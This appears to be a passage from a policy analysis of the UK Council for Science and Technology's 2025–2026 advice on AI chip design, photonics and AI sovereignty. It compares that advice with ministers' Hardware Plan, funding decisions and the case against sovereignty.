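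Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026). On 24 July the government added an AI Taskforce, chaired by Vallance. It is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with authority from the Prime Minister to get things done. Its job is to direct and carry out AI strategy and spread AI through public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The reporting lines are complicated. Narayan leads the Taskforce, which reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham.

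The Council for Science and Technology still has its own access to the Prime Minister, but on AI that access is now less direct than several others have. Its terms provide for a meeting at least once a year, while Vallance has a direct reporting line and Narayan attends Cabinet. Until July, the Council also had the practical advantage of being sponsored by the department that ran AI policy.

Vallance's appointment may soften this. He co-chaired the Council for five years and knows what it can do, so he may well ask it for help, though he needs it less than most people in his position would because he has his own contacts among scientists. A stronger argument for the Council is that the Taskforce has to deliver the government's AI strategy, which makes it an awkward source of advice on whether the strategy is right. Outsiders with no part in delivery can more easily say if it is wrong, and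 they can connect AI to energy, manufacturing or education, where the Council has worked before.

The AI Security Institute is the government's main adviser on the risks of the most capable models. The Taskforce's announced remit is growth and public services, and the Council does not appear to have published detailed advice on these risks. Moving the institute to the centre of government should help its warnings reach the Prime Minister. It also puts the testers in the same part of government as the people charged with speeding up the use of AI, and no independent committee is responsible for checking what happens to the testers' findings.

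## What has it advised on AI chips and AI sovereignty since 2025, and what did ministers do?

The Council for Science and Technology returned to AI in July 2025, when it sent ministers advice on AI chip design. It published the advice on 18 August. Nick McKeown, the Stanford engineer who had joined the Council earlier that year, led the work with Saul Klein, Sir John Lazar and Dame Lynn Gladden. The Council's *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) describes a probable "once-in-20-years opportunity" to build a profitable business in one of the world's largest markets.

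### Designing chips without making them

The Council thought Britain tended to confuse chip design with chip manufacturing. Designers produce detailed drawings, which manufacturers turn into chips. By its figures, a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture, but building a factory costs about $20 billion. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and pay others, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make their designs. This "fabless" model lets a start-up enter the market without the kind of state investment that launched TSMC.

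The Council chose AI chips because of their expected growth. It cited forecasts that the whole chip market would grow by about 8% a year, from $625 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2030, and that AI chip sales would grow by 30% a year to make up over half of the total. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Council's other expectations, because they imply that combined sales of all other chips will fall slightly by 2030, yet the Council also expected growth in chips for power control and optical communication. AI chips may still be the right choice, but the forecasts are too rough to show how big a British industry could become.

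The second argument was about dependence. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had promised to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", but it offered little on British-designed chips. The Council feared that the government's AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for new data centres, would fill with processors from one supplier with 90% of the market. It expected that dominance to end and wanted British companies ready to take a share. It also hoped a domestic industry would help secure supplies for business and the armed forces.

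The hope of secure supplies is the weaker part of the case, because a British company that followed the Council's advice would still need a foreign factory and licences for specialised design software. Export restrictions or a crisis over Taiwan could cut off its chips as easily as Nvidia's. Design skills would bring income and some bargaining power, but less independence than the word "sovereign" implies.

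The Council proposed a target of 50 new AI chip products in five years, including products from foreign companies' British design centres. The existing industry needed about 7,000 new designers over that period, and the target added 5,000, at 100 designers for each product. British universities produce about 9,000 electronic engineers a year. If a tenth of them went into chip design, the country would get 4,500 of the 12,000 designers it needed over five years.

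The Council's advice does not include a total cost. Designing and making 50 leading-edge chips would cost $7.5–10 billion, based on the Council's figures for one. The Council did not suggest how much of that the public should pay.

Its six recommendations were:

1. DSIT and the Department for Education should pay for more bursaries and fellowships in chip design, and commission a national course for universities to share.
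2. The same departments should consider more training in optoelectronics, the technology that links electronics with light, especially through Southampton's research centre.
3. DSIT and the Ministry of Defence, which were analysing the industry separately, should set clear objectives and coordinate their investment.
4. Government should coordinate its funding from the first grants to late-stage growth, and spend less where growth is slower.
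5. DSIT should make sure that small companies and academics can use chip facilities quickly and affordably, and the new UK Semiconductor Centre should have measurable targets.
6. Government should seek access to foreign manufacturing technology and design tools, including through trade negotiations.

The fourth and fifth recommendations would leave some groups worse off, which is unusual in advice of this kind. Britain has long invested in compound semiconductors, which are made from materials other than pure silicon, but the Council suggested giving most of them lower priority. It also reported complaints that the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, a government-backed technology centre, did not serve small companies well.

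In the trade press, eeNews Europe's *UK needs 7000 AI chip designers over the next five years* (2025) called the advice "yet another report", found its recommendations inconsistent and complained that it overlooked recent work on semiconductor skills, including four projects that had been under way for two years. The industry body techUK had also published a blueprint, *UK Plan for Chips* (2025), five months before the Council wrote, with chapters on chip design, skills, private capital and international partnerships. Unlike techUK, the Council was willing to prioritise AI chips over the rest of the industry.

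### What the government did about chips

In November 2025 ministers promised £100 million for an advance market commitment to buy a new kind of chip for inference, the running of AI models after training. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. Ministers raised the sum to £150 million on 8 June 2026 in the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the main policy on AI chips since the Council's advice.

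The plan brings together more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer | £750 million |
| A venture fund for hardware companies | up to £150 million |
| Research, prototypes and testing | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security | £18 million |

About two-thirds of the money therefore goes to something the Council had not requested in its chip advice. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, so the supercomputer could give British designers an important early customer. The Council's six recommendations had concentrated on training, finance and facilities, and did not include government purchases of chips.

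Ministers' actions match the Council's advice most closely on the Catapult. Less than a year after the Council criticised it and suggested moving money away from compound materials, ministers dropped "Compound" from its name and told it to focus on AI hardware.

Government action on finance also matches the Council's advice well. The Council wanted the state-owned British Business Bank to invest in venture capital funds that would commit some of their money to British chip companies. The bank now intends to invest up to £150 million in a fund for UK-based hardware companies, led by the Silicon Valley firm Playground Global. This would be its largest investment in any fund. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is also prioritising computing. It has bought a stake in the chip start-up Olix, its fifth equity investment, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK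 startup reinventing AI chips*.

The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced on 11 November 2026 that the fund and the bank had both invested in Fractile, the only British AI chip start-up that the Council had named in its advice. This is weak evidence that the advice influenced the investment, because Fractile had announced a £165 million funding round in May and any state investor looking for such companies would have known about it.

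Ministers moved in the Council's direction on skills, but on a much smaller scale. The Council had wanted 12,000 new chip designers. For comparison, the whole British semiconductor sector employed 16,350 people in 2024/25, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the plan. The number of undergraduate bursaries rises from 300 in 2025–26 to 500 in 2027–28, a total of 1,200 over three years, and they cover subjects such as materials science as well as electronics. The plan also funds a £12 million doctoral training centre in chip design and extra support for 500 PhD students. The bursaries were already being planned in 2025, when the Council welcomed "preliminary plans" for them.

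In October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an £18 million chip design academy, the nearest equivalent to the national course. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy* describes a programme to teach advanced design skills and connect researchers with manufacturers. The Council had suggested Edinburgh as one of four centres that could help write the course.

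Ministers did less with the other recommendations. A pilot scheme to give small companies access to design tools dates from the industrial strategy of June 2025, so it cannot be a response to advice sent in July. The Hardware Plan describes defence purchasing as a possible way to encourage new chips, but does not appear to set the joint objectives that the Council wanted from DSIT and the Ministry of Defence.

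Neither the main text of the plan nor the press release mentions the Council. But three of the five outsiders the Council thanked for contributing to its advice were Richard Grisenthwaite of the chip designer Arm, Kristen McLeod of the British Business Bank and Suraj Bramhavar of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. All three organisations later took on roles in the plan, and in the government's press release Grisenthwaite welcomed Arm's role. These contributors could have carried the Council's ideas into government, or they could equally have told the Council what government and industry already had in mind.

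### Photonics

The Council followed its chip advice with a letter on photonics, the technology of generating, controlling and detecting light. Photonics matters to AI because copper cables cannot keep up with the data that AI chips exchange, and the Council expects short optical links to replace many of these cables. In the letter, *CST advice on growth and global leadership in photonics* (2026), dated 19 February, the co-chairs told Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, that keeping technological niches such as photonics should be a national priority. They wanted a national roadmap, public purchasing that supports British companies, and more exports and international partnerships. The Hardware Plan, published less than four months later, includes photonics in its definition of AI hardware and makes heavy use of public purchasing. But ministers had already adopted public purchasing for AI chips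 in November 2025, so the letter can at most have encouraged them.

### The letter on AI sovereignty

In July 2026 the Council wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about how much of its AI Britain needs to control. The letter became public on 19 October. The Council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet national goals, gain economic and public value and stay resilient under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026).

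This definition does not require Britain to own most things. Its weakness is the word "enough", which lets ministers declare success at almost any level of dependence. To address this, the Council asked them to decide where national capability matters and where relying on others is acceptable. Sir Patrick Vallance and Lord Browne had endorsed a similar way of sorting technologies in 2021.

The Council was blunt about the alternative. "Without deliberate and urgent action, the UK risks becoming a high-value AI customer", it warned, in a passage quoted by Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*. It called for a national AI sovereignty plan and made four recommendations:

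- Map the country's AI ecosystem, to show what Britain has and what it lacks.
- Make one official responsible for coordinating investment decisions.
- Invest in skills, research, data and public trust.
- Develop selected AI capabilities at home while keeping trusted access to the leading foreign models.

The Council's most concrete proposal was to try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security. It suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for these trials. It also wanted ministers to consider the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for an open-source British model, which anybody could download and run.

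An open-source model would appeal to a government worried about being cut off, because no foreign company could withdraw a copy already running on British computers. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, the institute's chief executive, made the same argument about dependence in October. But his institute would be an obvious candidate to build the model, and the Council had helped to create the institute, so both had reasons to like the idea apart from its merits. Trials against the best foreign systems would be a fair way to test it.

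### Did ministers answer?

Politicians were already debating technology sovereignty when the Council joined in. The MP Dame Chi Onwurah had secured a Commons debate on it in March. Narayan (2026) wrote to her on 15 April, calling the subject "complex and multifaceted" and offering to discuss it further. In the spring the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised plans to increase Britain's sovereign AI capabilities.

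The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then called for an overall strategy on 7 July. Its members warned that allies might not always let Britain use the technologies it depends on, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. That article, from September, describes a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" and presents it as coming after the committee's warning. Set out by date, the events look different:

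| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The government publishes its £1.1 billion Hardware Plan |
| 7 July | The Commons committee calls for a sovereignty strategy |
| July | The Council writes to Narayan |
| September | SC Media UK describes a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" |
| 19 October | The Council's letter becomes public |
| 28 October | Healey delivers the Budget |

The "sovereignty plan" is almost certainly the Hardware Plan under another name, since both have the same total and the same £750 million for a supercomputer and chips. If so, it came a month before the committee's report and at least three weeks before the Council's letter, so it cannot be a reply to either. It also differs from the plan the committee and the Council wanted, because it covers chips and the people who design them but leaves AI models, data and public trust to other policies.

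As of early December, Narayan does not appear to have published a reply to the Council. Some later decisions are in line with its advice. Narayan gained a seat at Cabinet in July, and the new AI Taskforce has a remit to direct AI strategy. Together, these changes move towards a single point of coordination, but several public bodies still invest in AI companies, and ministers have not announced one official with authority over all of them.

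The Budget brought more money, in a package for AI safety and British technology companies that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts at more than £700 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, and lists another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. But most of the money, £415 million, is for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute. Even that work relies on foreign companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

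The government has a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups that covers the same services as the trials the Council proposed, with projects to cut NHS waiting lists and strengthen national security. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes it as part of the Sovereign AI programme. Ministers had already acted on computing time before the letter. In June they doubled the public supercomputing capacity available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund, and Narayan announced funding to give open-source developers access to computers, as Saran (2026) reports in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. Ministers do not appear to have committed to the Turing Institute's model.

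### The case against

The most direct objection to AI sovereignty is that it wastes money. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, warned in June that political pressure for it could lead countries to pay for inferior copies of technology they could already buy, according to ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026). Helberg thought they should spend the money on the next generation of inventions. His advice suits the United States, whose companies sell much of the technology, but the risk of waste is real. The risk is greater for a British general-purpose model, which would compete with existing products, than for new kinds of chips, where the market is still changing.

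Scale is a harder problem. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) called Britain's £2 billion of AI investment modest beside what other countries were spending, and warned of "managed dependence". Its researchers did not oppose sovereignty, but thought the government was paying for research and computers without ensuring that public bodies would use British AI. They also thought its agreements with large technology companies bought access but did little to build skills in Britain. The Council's proposed trials would address part of this if successful ones led to contracts.

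Money alone may not be enough either. Alwin Magimay of the consultancy PA Consulting told SC Media UK that organisations can gain a good deal of control through domestic hosting, smaller specialist models and the ability to switch suppliers. But Magimay argued that if foreign companies control the most capable models, the country has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The Council's plan would not achieve strategic sovereignty by that standard, because it expects Britain to keep using leading models from abroad.

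Others doubt that the stricter standard is achievable. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) uses the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. One way to avoid that dependence is to work together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise cooperation among middle powers, countries with some influence but without American or Chinese resources.

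People who think alliances matter more than home-grown models would put securing reliable terms of access and sharing costs with allies first. The Council accepts much of this, since it wants "trusted access" as well as domestic capability. The Commons committee's warning is the main reason not to rely on access alone, because an ally can change its policy much faster than Britain can train chip designers or build a supercomputer. The supercomputer in the Hardware Plan is not due until 2030.
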